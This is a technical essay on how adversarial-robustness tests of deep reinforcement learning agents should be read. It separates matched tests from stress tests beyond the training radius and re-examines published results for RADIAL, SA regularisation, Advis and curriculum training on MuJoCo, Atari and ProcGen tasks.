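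The worst-case return of a fixed agent cannot rise with the radius, so if the measured return rises by more than sampling error, the attack has not found the worst case at the larger radius. PA-AD could halve WocaR's return within a radius of 0.20, but anyone who had tested only with the Critic attack might have concluded that WocaR was immune up to that radius.

Testers can also check whether an attack works by running it at a very large radius. Suppose a program clips normalised readings to between −10 and 10. At a radius of 20, the attacker can show the agent any observation, so it can show the same one at every step. The tester can estimate the damage without training an attacker, by feeding each of a few hundred recorded observations to the agent for a whole episode. If the lowest average return is confirmed on new episodes, the strongest possible attack must lower the return at least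 that far. An attack that leaves the agent with a much higher return at radius 20 isn't working properly.

Evaluators have to measure the floor separately for each agent and task, because it may not be zero. A Hopper or Walker2d robot collects some reward before it falls, and a HalfCheetah robot can run backwards and finish with a negative total.

An attack is sometimes weak because the tester raised the radius but left another setting unchanged. PGD with ten steps of 0.01 can move a reading by at most 0.1, so raising the limit from 0.1 to 20 has no effect unless the tester also raises the step size or the number of steps. Passing the large-radius check is necessary but not sufficient, because an attack that succeeds at 20 may still miss a damaging perturbation at 0.1.

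### Three defences on Walker2d

Andam and colleagues tested three of their defences at several radii, using only Robust Sarsa attacks. The training radius for Walker2d is 0.05, so the last two columns below are stress tests. Values after ± are standard deviations.

| Defence | No attack | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advis | 4,627 ± 907 | 3,190 ± 1,223 | 1,936 ± 933 | 910 ± 997 |
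| SA regularisation | 6,129 ± 883 | 803 ± 1,691 | 410 ± 58 | 107 ± 55 |
| RADIAL | 3,114 ± 188 | 543 ± 658 | 542 ± 303 | 476 ± 8 |

This reading assumes that each row reports the same agents at every radius. If the researchers had retrained the agents for each radius, every column would be a matched test. Andam and colleagues describe no retraining, and the 0.05 column repeats their main results exactly. In HalfCheetah, RADIAL earned 4,035, 4,036 and 4,028 at three radii, and separately trained agents would be unlikely to agree so closely. The agents were therefore probably the same, but confirming this would require the saved configuration of each attack.

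When the radius increases from 0.05 to 0.10, RADIAL keeps 88 per cent of its return, Advis keeps 29 per cent and SA regularisation keeps 13 per cent. RADIAL looks the most stable by this measure because it had already lost 2,571 of its 3,114 points at 0.05, where its return is the lowest of the three. At 0.10, Advis still earns almost twice as much as RADIAL.

SA regularisation also lost most of its return inside the training radius. For both methods, the important result is the robustness failure at 0.05, and the results at larger radii add little. Only Advis had a substantial return left at 0.05, so its row is the most informative about behaviour beyond the training radius. Its return declines fairly steadily, by 1,254 points between 0.05 and 0.075 and by another 1,026 between 0.075 and 0.10.

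The order of RADIAL and SA regularisation at 0.05 is uncertain because the standard deviations are large. The order also depends on the attack. SA regularisation had the higher return under Robust Sarsa, but its lowest return across all three types of learned attacker at that radius was 401, compared with 543 for RADIAL.

The standard deviations also help show how the agents fail. The main figures are interquartile means, which a few unusually good episodes would not raise. If one episode in nine earned 6,100 and the rest earned 800, the interquartile mean would be 800 and the standard deviation about 1,670, close to the figures for SA regularisation at 0.05. At 0.075 its standard deviation is only 58, so almost every episode must have gone badly. The agent may therefore have had a few good episodes at the training radius and none just beyond it.

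An owner's estimate of the margin depends on the attack used. Suppose the lowest acceptable return is 2,000. Under Robust Sarsa, a straight line between the Advis results at 0.05 and 0.075 crosses that level at about 0.074, which suggests a margin of 0.024. SA-RL was a stronger attack on Advis and reduced its return to 2,155 at 0.05, 155 points above the acceptable level. If the return under SA-RL falls at the same rate as under Robust Sarsa, the margin is only about 0.003.

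The Hopper results show how a stress test can hide a difference at the training radius. Under Robust Sarsa, Advis leads SA regularisation by 250 points at 0.075, the radius at which these agents trained. At 0.10 the lead is 37 points, with standard deviations above 500 for both, so a tester who ran only the larger radius would have concluded that the two defences performed about equally.

Andam and colleagues also tested HalfCheetah agents at 0.05 and 0.075. Those agents trained at 0.15, so both radii are within their threat model. A radius of 0.075 is a stress test for the Walker2d agents, a matched test for the Hopper agents and an easier test than training for the HalfCheetah agents.

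### The return that any policy could keep

At a large enough radius, an attacker can hide information that the agent needs, and no training method can restore it. A game with two states shows the radius at which this begins. In each of 100 rounds, the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of earlier rounds. The agent sees the number and presses either button A, which earns a point in state 0, or button B, which earns a point in state 1.

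Without an attacker, an agent can earn all 100 points by pressing A for numbers below 0.5 and B otherwise. The table compares this threshold agent with a coin-tossing agent and with the best expected score that any memoryless policy (one that uses only the current observation) can guarantee.

| Largest perturbation ε | Threshold agent | Coin-tossing agent | Best guaranteed score |
|---|---|---|---|
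| 0.3 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Once ε reaches 0.5, the attacker can show 0.5 in both states. A memoryless policy must then press A with the same probability p in each. It is correct with probability p in state 0 and 1 − p in state 1, so its average accuracy is one half whatever p is. At ε = 0.6, the attacker can make the threshold agent press the wrong button every time by showing 0.6 in state 0 and 0.4 in state 1.

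Suppose a defence trained at a radius of 0.3 produced the threshold agent, and a tester reports that the agent's score falls from 100 to 0 at a radius of 0.6. No policy could have avoided half of that loss, so that half is not evidence about the defence. A policy designed for 0.6 would have avoided the other half by choosing at random, but the avoidable loss does not refute a claim about 0.3.

Memory would not help in this game because earlier rounds provide no information about the current one. If the state changed slowly or followed a pattern, an agent with memory might infer the true state despite the attack. The ceiling therefore depends on the kind of policy the comparison allows.

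If two observations are a distance d apart, an attacker can make them look identical once the radius reaches d/2. For example, if two video-game frames differ only in the position of a ball 100 grey levels brighter than its background, an ℓ∞ attacker needs a radius of 50/255 to make them identical, by showing the ball at half its contrast in both places. The largest radius in the RADIAL tests on Atari was 5/255, so this kind of confusion could not explain a collapse there, although fainter details can disappear at smaller radii.

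### Control agents trained at the outer radius

Nobody can calculate the ceiling exactly in realistic tasks, so the tester can instead train a control agent at the larger radius, using the same method and tuning it just as carefully. Suppose, with invented figures, that a Walker2d agent trained at 0.05 earns 900 at a radius of 0.10, and a control agent trained at 0.10 earns 2,600 under equally thorough attacks. The method can then do better at 0.10 than the first agent does, which gives the owner a reason to retrain. Comparing the two agents' clean returns shows how much return the extra protection would sacrifice when there is no attack.

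If the control also earns only 900, the task may be impossible at 0.10, the method may be unable to train at that radius, or the tester may have chosen poor settings. If a control trained with another method earns 2,600 under strong attacks, the task is probably not the obstacle. If every control fails, the cause remains uncertain. Andam and colleagues report no results for agents trained at 0.10, so it is unclear how much of the fall in Advis's return from 3,190 to 910 another policy could have avoided.

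An undefended agent is a useful control here too. In the Hopper results of Chen and colleagues, ATLA lost almost a third of its clean return at a radius of 0.10, but it still earned 179, compared with 107 for undefended PPO.

### Limiting an attack by the reward it leaves attainable

Another way to deal with the ceiling is to rule out attacks that make the task impossible. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* uses the example of a narrow bridge. On open ground, an agent may recover even if an attacker removes nearly all the information from its observations. The same attack on the bridge could make crossing impossible, however long the agent trains. If another route is only slightly worse, a robust agent should learn to avoid the bridge. If every route crosses the bridge, the attack there has to be weak enough that the agent can still get across. A single radius for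 all states cannot allow strong attacks on open ground while limiting them on such a bridge.

The paper therefore defines the limit by reward. Let Q_clean be the best return attainable after a given state and action when nobody interferes, and Q_worst the best attainable against the strongest attacker in the original set. An attack preserves a fraction α of the reward if some policy adapted to that attack can still earn at least

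Q_worst + α(Q_clean − Q_worst).

If Q_clean is 100, Q_worst is 20 and α is 0.6, the attack must leave a return of at least 68 attainable. At α = 0 the limit excludes nothing from the original set, and at α = 1 the attack is not allowed to reduce the attainable return.

The definition relies on optimal policies, which are unavailable in realistic tasks, so the method instead uses a slowly updated copy of the agent in training and a network that predicts the copy's return for each perturbation size. At every step it tries 40 sizes, each three-quarters of the one before, and finds the largest that meets the condition. It then draws the size at random from a distribution mostly below that value. Because the predictions depend on the agent's ability, two agents tested at the same α can face attackers of different strength. Comparing defences would therefore require a common reference policy.

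The researchers took a HalfCheetah agent trained with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control, and trained it under attack for another 30 million steps. Agents trained at one constant ℓ2 perturbation size did well at that size, but their robustness transferred poorly to much smaller or larger ones. Training on randomly drawn sizes protected agents over a wider range. These results cover only one task and three training seeds, but they suggest that a decline beyond the training radius is a normal consequence of training at a single size rather than a sign of a fault in a particular defence.

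The attack always moves the observation by exactly the chosen length, so an attacker set to 0.15 cannot make a perturbation of 0.05. This may explain the weak results at smaller sizes, even though a smaller radius cannot lower the worst-case return. An agent could learn to cope with errors of length 0.15 and remain vulnerable to shorter ones, which a real attacker with a limit of 0.15 could use. This is another reason to report the lowest return found at any size up to the radius.

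The adaptive method with α = 0.6 did better under attack than training on random sizes, but in some of the additional tests, agents trained for one size slightly outperformed it at that size. A designer who expects a range of errors has good reason to train on a range, though a specialised agent may be better when the error is known precisely.

### Sizing perturbations by the tolerated loss

A test that uses one radius for every reading also does not show which reading caused a collapse. Chen and colleagues added a constant error to one Hopper reading at a time and ran an undefended PPO agent for 20 episodes each time. The agent's average return without error was 3,548. The table gives the results for four of the 11 readings.

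| Constant error | Torso height | Torso angle | Vertical velocity | Torso angular velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,283 | 3,581 | 3,435 | 3,476 |
| 0.2 | 2,169 | 3,576 | 3,035 | 3,396 |
| 0.3 | 1,501 | 3,469 | 1,968 | 1,627 |
| 0.4 | 1,094 | 3,584 | 995 | 415 |

An error of 0.4 in the torso angle has no clear effect, while the same error in the torso's angular velocity reduces the return by 88 per cent. For errors up to 0.3, torso height is the most sensitive reading, but at 0.4 it is angular velocity. These are not worst-case results, because the errors were constant and in one direction, but they are easy to obtain and could help an owner decide which sensor to improve first.

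Chen and colleagues use this variation to design a different kind of test. The tester first chooses β, the largest acceptable loss of discounted return. The method then searches for a limit rᵢ(s) on the error in each reading i at each state s. It makes these limits as large as possible on average, while ensuring that no attacker who stays within them can reduce the return by more than β.

Solving this problem exactly would require knowing which states the agent visits under every possible attack. Chen and colleagues use the states it visits without an attack instead, and add a penalty for attacks that change the policy a great deal. After further approximations, the limit for each reading becomes

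rᵢ(s) = (κ − |gᵢ(s)|) / Mᵢ(s).

Here gᵢ measures how quickly a small error in reading i changes the expected quality of the agent's action. Mᵢ is positive and larger when the policy reacts strongly to that reading. The number κ is the same for all readings and states and grows with β. For example, if κ = 0.1 and gᵢ = 0.02, a reading with Mᵢ = 2 has a limit of 0.04, while one with Mᵢ = 0.2 has a limit of 0.4.

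The tests covered four values of β, the intended maximum loss, on four kinds of agent in three environments. In 37 of the 48 combinations, the largest loss under any of the four attacks stayed within β. The method was least reliable at β = 40, where 5 of the 12 combinations exceeded the limit and ATLA on Hopper lost 128 points, more than three times β. Still, β was a better guide to the damage than the ordinary ℓ∞ radius ε. At ε = 0.20, losses on HalfCheetah ranged from 12 points for SA regularisation to 399 for undefended PPO.

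The penalty weight needs separate tuning for each agent, and small changes can matter. For WocaR on Hopper at β = 40, reducing the weight from 0.2 to 0.15 increased the loss from 22 to 189 points. Chen and colleagues trained their PA-AD attackers with only one learning rate, so a more thorough search might find larger losses. β is therefore best treated as a target rather than a guarantee.

The method adapts the attack to each agent, and if it works, all the agents should lose roughly β. Comparing their returns at the same β would therefore be misleading, and it is more informative to compare the size of the errors each can tolerate. On Hopper, agents with SA regularisation tolerated larger errors than the others in nearly every reading. The limits could go as high as 2.5, about 33 times the customary Hopper radius. If any limit exceeds the training radius, a loss of return is a stress observation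 unless the recorded perturbations stayed inside that radius. An owner can still compare each limit with the known accuracy of the corresponding sensor.

### Reporting a stress test

A reader can interpret a stress result only alongside the same agent's return at its training radius, under the same type of attack. The report also needs the norm, the units, the attack settings and the results of any control agents. For the Walker2d results above, suitable wording would be:

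> We stress-tested this Advis agent, which was trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.05 per step, measured in standard deviations of each reading. Under the Robust Sarsa attack, it earned 3,190 at 0.05 and 910 at 0.10. The larger radius is outside its training threat model, so the result at 0.10 does not refute a claim of robustness at 0.05. We did not test an agent trained at 0.10, so we do not know how much of the drop was avoidable.

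Short summaries need the same care, because a few words can turn a stress observation into a verdict on the defence.

| Misleading summary | More accurate summary |
|---|---|
| Robust Sarsa breaks Advis at 0.10 | Advis, trained at 0.05, earns 910 under Robust Sarsa at 0.10 |
| RADIAL is the most stable defence | RADIAL loses 83 per cent of its clean return by 0.05 and little more by 0.10 |
| WocaR is robust up to 0.20 on Walker2d | The Critic attack does not reduce WocaR's return at 0.20, but PA-AD halves it |

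A plot should mark the training radius with a vertical line. In the plot below, A stands for Advis, S for SA regularisation and R for RADIAL. Returns are rounded to the nearest 500. The points at radius zero are clean returns, and the others are returns under Robust Sarsa.

```
Return
     |   matched tests    :    stress tests
6000 |S                   :
5500 |                    :
5000 |                    :
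4500 |A                   :
4000 |                    :
3500 |                    :
3000 |R                   A
2500 |                    :
2000 |                    :         A
1500 |                    :
1000 |                    S                   A
 500 |                    R         SR        R
   0 |                    :                   S
     +--------------------+---------+---------+
      0                 0.05      0.075     0.10
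                    Radius of the attack
```

The plot leaves the points unconnected because Andam and colleagues report no Walker2d results between 0 and 0.05. SA regularisation loses more than 5,000 points somewhere in that interval, and a straight line would suggest an unmeasured steady decline. One or two extra tests inside the training radius would show where the loss begins. If the agents had trained at different radii, each would need its own vertical line.

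## Published comparisons that mixed threat models

Published tables of returns under attack rarely mark which attack radii exceed the training radius. A reader who marks them may find that a ranking depends entirely on these stress tests, or that it is the same within and beyond the training radius.

### RADIAL and attacks five times stronger

Oikarinen and colleagues compared RADIAL with SA-DQN, which applies SA regularisation to a deep Q-network, on four Atari games. Both defences were trained at 1/255. The table gives mean returns over 20 episodes under ten-step PGD.

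| Game | Agent | No attack | 1/255 (matched) | 3/255 (stress) | 5/255 (stress) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | Undefended DQN | 1,325.5 | 29.5 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 1,237.6 | 1,237.0 | 1,213.0 | 1,130.0 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 1,349.5 | 1,349.5 | 1,348.0 | 1,182.5 |
| Freeway | Undefended DQN | 33.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 27.7 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
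| Pong | Undefended DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.9 |
| | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.8 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| RoadRunner | Undefended DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
| | RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |

From these results they concluded that RADIAL agents resist perturbations up to five times stronger better than earlier methods do.

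At 1/255, the radius they trained for, both defences keep nearly all of their clean return under this attack in every game. RADIAL leads by about 112 points on BankHeist and 3 on Freeway, but these leads are almost the same without an attack. On Pong and RoadRunner, the two differ by no more than sampling error. The matched column is therefore evidence that RADIAL loses less clean return on BankHeist and Freeway, but not that it is more robust.

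A second matched test, which Oikarinen and colleagues call the greedy worst-case reward, does separate RADIAL from SA-DQN at 1/255. At each step, the evaluator calculates guaranteed bounds on the value of every action inside the ball, identifies the actions an attacker might be able to induce, and makes the agent take the one with the lowest value. On RoadRunner, RADIAL earned 45,770 and SA-DQN earned nothing.

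RADIAL's high score is stronger evidence than SA-DQN's zero, because the guaranteed limits ruled out any change of action on 99.4 per cent of RADIAL's steps. These limits can be wider than the true range, so the list may include actions that no real perturbation could cause. SA-DQN could therefore survive every actual attack despite scoring zero. The measure can still miss the worst sequence of actions, since it picks the worst action one step at a time. In a small check on the first 80 frames of Freeway, it agreed with an exhaustive search at three radii and in 37 of 40 episodes at two others, and was too optimistic in the remaining three episodes.

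The large gaps in return under PGD are all in the stress columns. At 5/255, RADIAL wins every point on Pong while SA-DQN loses nearly all, and on RoadRunner RADIAL's return is seven times SA-DQN's. RADIAL matches or beats SA-DQN at every attacked radius, so including the larger radii made a small difference very large but didn't change the order of the two defences.

The claim about attacks five times stronger can be tested at 5/255, although the agents were not trained for that radius. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* tested it there with the released agents and stronger attacks. RADIAL's score on Pong fell from 21 to −17.7 when PGD used 30 steps instead of ten. On BankHeist, the lowest return across four attacks was 581.5 for RADIAL and 1,126 for SA-DQN, which reverses their order. On RoadRunner, RADIAL stayed ahead, 7,195 to 985.

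The extended claim therefore fails on Pong and is much weaker on the other two games. The original claim, robustness at 1/255, is untouched.

RADIAL's results with a second algorithm, asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), depend even more on the stress columns. A3C learns a policy directly, using many copies of the game at once. On BankHeist at 1/255, an undefended A3C agent scored 1,102.5 and the RADIAL version scored 975. RADIAL led at 3/255, by 949 to 534.5, and at 5/255, by 712 to 115. On Pong, the undefended agent scored the full 21 points at both 1/255 and 3/255.

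Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that A3C's network is naturally less sensitive to small input changes because it includes max-pooling layers. Ten-step PGD at 1/255 is therefore too weak to show a benefit from defending A3C. The greedy worst-case reward at the same radius does show a benefit. On BankHeist, it is 851.5 for RADIAL and 0.5 for the undefended agent.

### How the outer radius can favour either side

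The same agent can look excellent or worse than useless, depending on the size of the perturbations used to test it. Oikarinen and colleagues also trained RADIAL with PPO at 1/255 on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and tested it at up to 5/255. The curriculum researchers later attacked the same released agents at 10/255 and beyond. The table combines both sets of results for the game levels used in training.

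| Game | Agent | No attack | 1/255 | 5/255 | 10/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | Undefended PPO | 30.2 | 25.7 | 8.8 | 2.4 | −0.7 |
| | RADIAL-PPO | 28.0 | 27.9 | 27.5 | −0.9 | −1.6 |
| Jumper | Undefended PPO | 8.7 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| | RADIAL-PPO | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 2.5 |

On FruitBot, RADIAL outscores the undefended agent by about 2 points at its training radius and by almost 19 at 5/255, but scores below it at 10/255. Part of that drop may come from the longer attack, because the tests up to 5/255 used ten steps of PGD and those at larger radii used 30. Both agents faced the same attack at each radius, however, so the comparison between these two agents at 10/255 is still fair.

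On Jumper, the matched result is a tie, and RADIAL has a lower clean return. Reporting only the 5/255 result would suggest that the defence doubles the return under attack, while reporting only the 20/255 result would suggest that it makes the agent worse. Neither result shows whether RADIAL works at 1/255, where this attack reduces the undefended agent's return by about a quarter and doesn't reduce RADIAL's.

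A flat return curve can be weak evidence of robustness. In CoinRun, a third ProcGen game, RADIAL's return stayed between 7.1 and 7.3 at every radius up to 5/255. The curriculum researchers left CoinRun out of their own tests because always choosing the same action earned about as much, whatever the size of the attack.

RADIAL's tests on three simulated robot tasks all used the MAD attack. The attack's perturbations went beyond the training radius on two tasks and stayed within it on the third.

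| Robot and training radius | Agent | No attack | 0.0375 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, 0.075 | SA regularisation | 3,776 | 3,924 | 3,264 | 3,652 |
| | RADIAL | 5,252 | 5,108 | 4,475 | 3,895 |
| Hopper, 0.075 | SA regularisation | 3,585 | 3,365 | 3,165 | 2,248 |
| | RADIAL | 3,738 | 3,685 | 3,252 | 2,499 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | SA regularisation | 4,175 | 4,169 | 4,179 | 4,173 |
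| | RADIAL | 4,724 | 4,630 | 4,480 | 4,009 |

On Walker2d and Hopper, only the last column (0.15) is a stress test. RADIAL is ahead in every column, so leaving out the last one would not change the ranking. The SA agent's return on Walker2d rises from 3,264 at radius 0.075 to 3,652 at 0.15, so the attack at the larger radius missed perturbations that it had found at the smaller one. RADIAL still ranks first at 0.15 if the SA agent's return there is replaced with 3,264.

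All the HalfCheetah tests are at or below the training radius of 0.15, and the order of the two defences changes within that range. RADIAL leads up to 0.075 and SA regularisation leads at 0.15, although the gap of 165 points is only about 1.4 times RADIAL's standard error of 120. An undefended PPO agent beat both defences up to 0.075, where it scored 5,179, but fell to 1,484 at 0.15. This test therefore shows a benefit from either defence at only one of the three radii, the full training radius. MAD is also a weak attack, so none of these figures is a good estimate of worst-case performance.

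### Curriculum learning on Pong

The curriculum paper's main result compares agents with very different training radii. Its method, bootstrapped opportunistic curriculum learning (BCL), trains an agent in phases. Each phase raises the radius by 1/255 and starts from the best agent found in the previous phase. One version runs every phase several times, and the other skips ahead when the agent already withstands the next radius. Both versions start from the released RADIAL agent and train on observations altered by an attack instead of on calculated bounds.

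On Pong, the BCL agents lost almost no reward at 25/255. The researchers contrast this with the RADIAL agent's reward of −17.7 at 5/255. Their tables also include several agents they trained themselves.

| Agent | Trained for | 10/255 | 20/255 | 25/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | 1/255 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 1/255 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| Adversarial training in one phase | 25/255 | 9.9 | −20.8 | −21.0 |
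| BCL, every phase | 25/255 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| BCL, skipping phases | Up to 25/255 | 21.0 | 20.9 | 20.9 |

The paper gives BCL's target training radius for Pong as 30/255 in one list of settings and 25/255 in the appendix. The number of training runs shows that 25/255 is correct. The version that runs every phase started from 3/255 and took 66 runs, with three runs per phase, so it had 22 phases and ended at 25/255. A target of 30/255 would have needed 81 runs.

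Every test in this table is matched for BCL but is a stress test for SA-DQN and RADIAL, at ten or more times their training radius. The comparison with these two baselines therefore shows that an agent trained for 25/255 does better on these tests than agents trained for 1/255, which would be likely for almost any working method.

### RADIAL at rising radii

The same paper includes a much better control, in which the researchers continued training RADIAL with its own loss while raising the radius by 1/255 at a time. They tried a simple version with one run per phase and a bootstrapped version with up to three. They stopped training when the clean return stayed below a threshold for two phases in a row, and kept the best agent found during training.

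The researchers do not list the radius at which each Pong agent finished, but the number of runs sets an upper limit. In the simple form, ten runs consist of eight usable phases and two failed ones, so the last usable radius is 9/255. In the bootstrapped form, the two failed phases take three runs each, so a total of 29 runs leaves at most 23 earlier phases, ending at 24/255. The same calculation gives 13/255 for BankHeist and 12/255 for RoadRunner, which are the radii from which the researchers say they continued training on those games.

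| RADIAL agent on Pong | Training radius | 10/255 | 20/255 | 25/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released agent | 1/255 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| Bootstrapped, first attempt | At most 3/255 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| Simple, second attempt | At most 3/255 | −20.6 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| Simple, third attempt | At most 3/255 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
| Simple, first attempt | At most 9/255 | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |
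| Bootstrapped, second attempt | At most 16/255 | 21.0 | −20.9 | −21.0 |
| Bootstrapped, third attempt | At most 24/255 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −16.6 |

Every agent in the table had a clean return of 21. Agents that could have trained for a larger radius collapse at a larger radius, and the best of them loses no return at 20/255. RADIAL's −17.7 at 5/255 is therefore mostly due to training at 1/255, and is little evidence of what the method can do when trained for a larger radius.

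The results were similar in the other games. On RoadRunner at a radius of 10/255, the released RADIAL agent earned 495, and the middle of three bootstrapped RADIAL agents earned 37,865. On BankHeist at the same radius, the released agent earned 0, and the middle bootstrapped agent earned 1,223.5.

The researchers suggest that RADIAL should be limited to small radii because its bounds become looser as the radius grows. It calculates them by interval bound propagation, which passes ranges of possible values through the network one layer at a time and treats the values within a layer as if they varied independently. Suppose two units both copy an input x that can move by ε either way, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The true result is always zero, but the method allows for anything between −2ε and 2ε. This excess grows with ε and accumulates over layers. At a large radius, RADIAL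 would penalise the network for overlaps between actions that no perturbation can cause, and the network could most easily avoid the penalty by reacting less to the screen.

Their own runs support a weaker form of this argument. In the runs they built on, RADIAL stopped improving when its clean return fell too far, which happened at a radius of no more than 13/255 on BankHeist and 12/255 on RoadRunner. One of the three bootstrapped attempts on Pong stopped at 3/255. But those radii are 3 to 24 times the baseline's radius in the headline comparison. Loose bounds also mattered little at 1/255. When Oikarinen and colleagues trained RADIAL with tighter bounds that took more compute, the return at that radius was about the same on three games and lower on RoadRunner.

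### What the curriculum gains at equal radii

Part of BCL's advantage remains when the training radii match. The researchers trained nine Pong agents in a single phase, three each at 10/255, 20/255 and 25/255. All nine scored −19.4 or worse when evaluated at 25/255, while the six BCL agents scored between 20.1 and 21.0. The three single-phase agents trained at 25/255 are a matched control, and their scores show that reaching that radius gradually works far better than starting there.

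However, the methods received unequal amounts of training. The researchers describe the computation as equal because every run lasted 4.5 million frames, but the single-phase agents had one run each, while the full version of BCL used 66 and the skipping version used about 20. At 12 hours a run, the full version would take about 33 days on one graphics card. Single-phase training might improve with more time or with several attempts to choose from, but its uniformly poor results make it unlikely that this would close the whole gap.

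At the largest radius on BankHeist and RoadRunner, BCL's gain falls from very large to substantial when measured against a fairer baseline. The best version of BCL in these settings trains RADIAL at increasing radii, then switches to training on attacked observations.

| Agent | BankHeist at 15/255 | RoadRunner at 15/255 |
|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN, trained at 1/255 | 16 | 0 |
| RADIAL-DQN, trained at 1/255 | 0 | 0 |
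| RADIAL at rising radii | 228.5 | 6,350 |
| RADIAL at rising radii, then attacked observations | 961.5 | 25,325 |

The values in the last row are about four times those in the row above for both games. Even this control is slightly unequal, because the RADIAL agents had trained only to 13/255 and 12/255.

With PPO on FruitBot, the curriculum's advantage disappears when the comparison is with an agent trained at 20/255 in one phase. At 20/255, the released RADIAL agent scored −1.6 and a curriculum agent scored 24.2, but the agent trained in one phase scored 24.4. The curriculum did help on Jumper at 40/255, where three curriculum agents that started from an undefended agent scored between 6.0 and 7.8, compared with 3.5 to 4.0 for agents trained directly at 40/255.

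At the smallest shared radius, the ranking changes on at least one game. The paper has no results for its agents at 1/255, but an agent's worst-case return cannot exceed its clean return. On BankHeist, the version that leads at 15/255 has a clean return of 1,215, while RADIAL scored 1,349.5 at 1/255 under ten-step PGD and 1,344.5 by the greedy worst-case measure. An owner who expects errors of one grey level should therefore prefer the older RADIAL agent. On Pong, both methods reach the maximum of 21, so they would probably tie at 1/255.

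The paper handles attack strength better than its choice of headline baseline. It attacked its DQN agents with PGD and with three variants of FGSM from random starting points, and reported the lowest return. This mattered for the RADIAL agents at larger radii, whose gradients on Pong had become almost zero. At 15/255, one such agent on RoadRunner kept all of its 41,045 points under 30-step PGD, but an attack that tried 1,000 random starting points for each observation cut its return to 6,350. A matched comparison using only PGD would have put RADIAL level with the best agents at a radius where its return collapsed under the random-start attack.

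### Natural changes to the image

Korkmaz, in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested Atari agents with image changes that require no knowledge of the agent and are the same for every policy. These were small shifts and rotations, perspective changes, blurring, brightness and contrast changes, and compression artefacts.

She compared them with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that makes an agent change its preferred action. She judged how visible each change was using a perceptual distance, which compares the activations an image-recognition network produces for the original and perturbed images. This distance tracks human judgements of similarity, and lower values mean the images look more alike.

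| Change | Pong: distance | Pong: score | BankHeist: distance | BankHeist: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 0.613 | −20.8 | 0.066 | 15 |
| Perspective | 0.014 | −20.9 | 0.040 | 1 |
| Blurring | 0.035 | −21.0 | 0.167 | 18 |
| Rotation | 0.102 | −20.6 | 0.052 | 2 |
| Brightness and contrast | 0.219 | −21.0 | 0.031 | 17 |
| Shift | 0.246 | −21.0 | 0.049 | 13 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.251 | −19.4 | 0.024 | 17 |

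The natural changes did about as much damage as the optimised attack, and all but one of those in the table were less visible. The rotation was 3 degrees on Pong and 1.4 on BankHeist, and the shifts were one or two pixels in each direction.

Korkmaz then applied such changes to SA-DQN agents and to agents with ordinary training. She reports that the SA-DQN agents were more vulnerable to several of the changes, and concludes that ordinary training produces more robust policies.

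Her case for redefining robustness rests partly on who could carry out each attack. An optimised attack usually requires an attacker who can read the agent's network, alter its observations in real time, and solve a new optimisation problem at each step. A tilted camera or a change in the light needs no attacker. If training against the first kind of perturbation makes agents worse at handling the second, she argues, researchers should say so openly, and calling the resulting agents "certified robust" is misleading. She also worries that the field's focus on worst-case perturbations biases what researchers study next.

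SA-DQN's robustness claim does not cover these natural changes. It was trained against perturbations of at most one grey level per pixel (an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255), and all the natural changes can exceed that limit. The brightness setting for Pong multiplies each pixel by 1.7 and adds 40, so a black pixel rises by 40 grey levels, forty times the training radius. Shifting the picture by one pixel changes the edge of an object by its full contrast with the background, which may be 100 grey levels or more. A collapse under these changes is a stress-test result and does not refute the robustness claim at 1/255.

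Enlarging the ℓ∞ radius would not resolve the mismatch, though. If a ball on the screen is 100 grey levels brighter than its background, an ℓ∞ threat model that includes a one-pixel shift needs a radius of about 100/255. At that radius an attacker could also erase the ball, and no policy could be expected to cope. A person can easily handle small shifts, but any ℓ∞ threat model that includes them also includes impossible tasks, so a designer who wants protection against shifts has to train for shifts. This is the best argument for Korkmaz's position, since researchers who only enlarged ε would never reach the changes she tested.

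Her comparison also has a strength that the Pong comparison lacked, because neither the ordinary nor the defended agent had trained for these changes. If both faced the same settings, a lower score for the defended agent is evidence that the defence has a real side effect, which matters to anyone choosing an agent for a camera that might move. It supports the narrower conclusion that training for 1/255 can reduce tolerance of natural changes. Whether the defended agent is "less robust" overall depends on which threats the term covers.

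Oikarinen and colleagues had already conceded much of this about their own method, RADIAL. They write that it addresses only one axis of robustness, and warn that terms such as "certified defense" may sound too convincing to non-experts. They also suggest extending it to changes in contrast and brightness, which they consider more realistic for agents that rely on cameras.

### Changes to the state of the environment

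*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, the 2025 study of altered starting states, used RADIAL agents trained at 1/255 as its baseline because no closer defence was available. No choice of radius would make the agents' training match the test. Even a perfect RADIAL agent, whose action never changes inside the ball, might not have learned how to act from a starting position it had never visited.

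The comparison therefore shows only whether RADIAL's protection transfers to the new problem. Ranking the two methods on general robustness would also require testing the new method against false observations.

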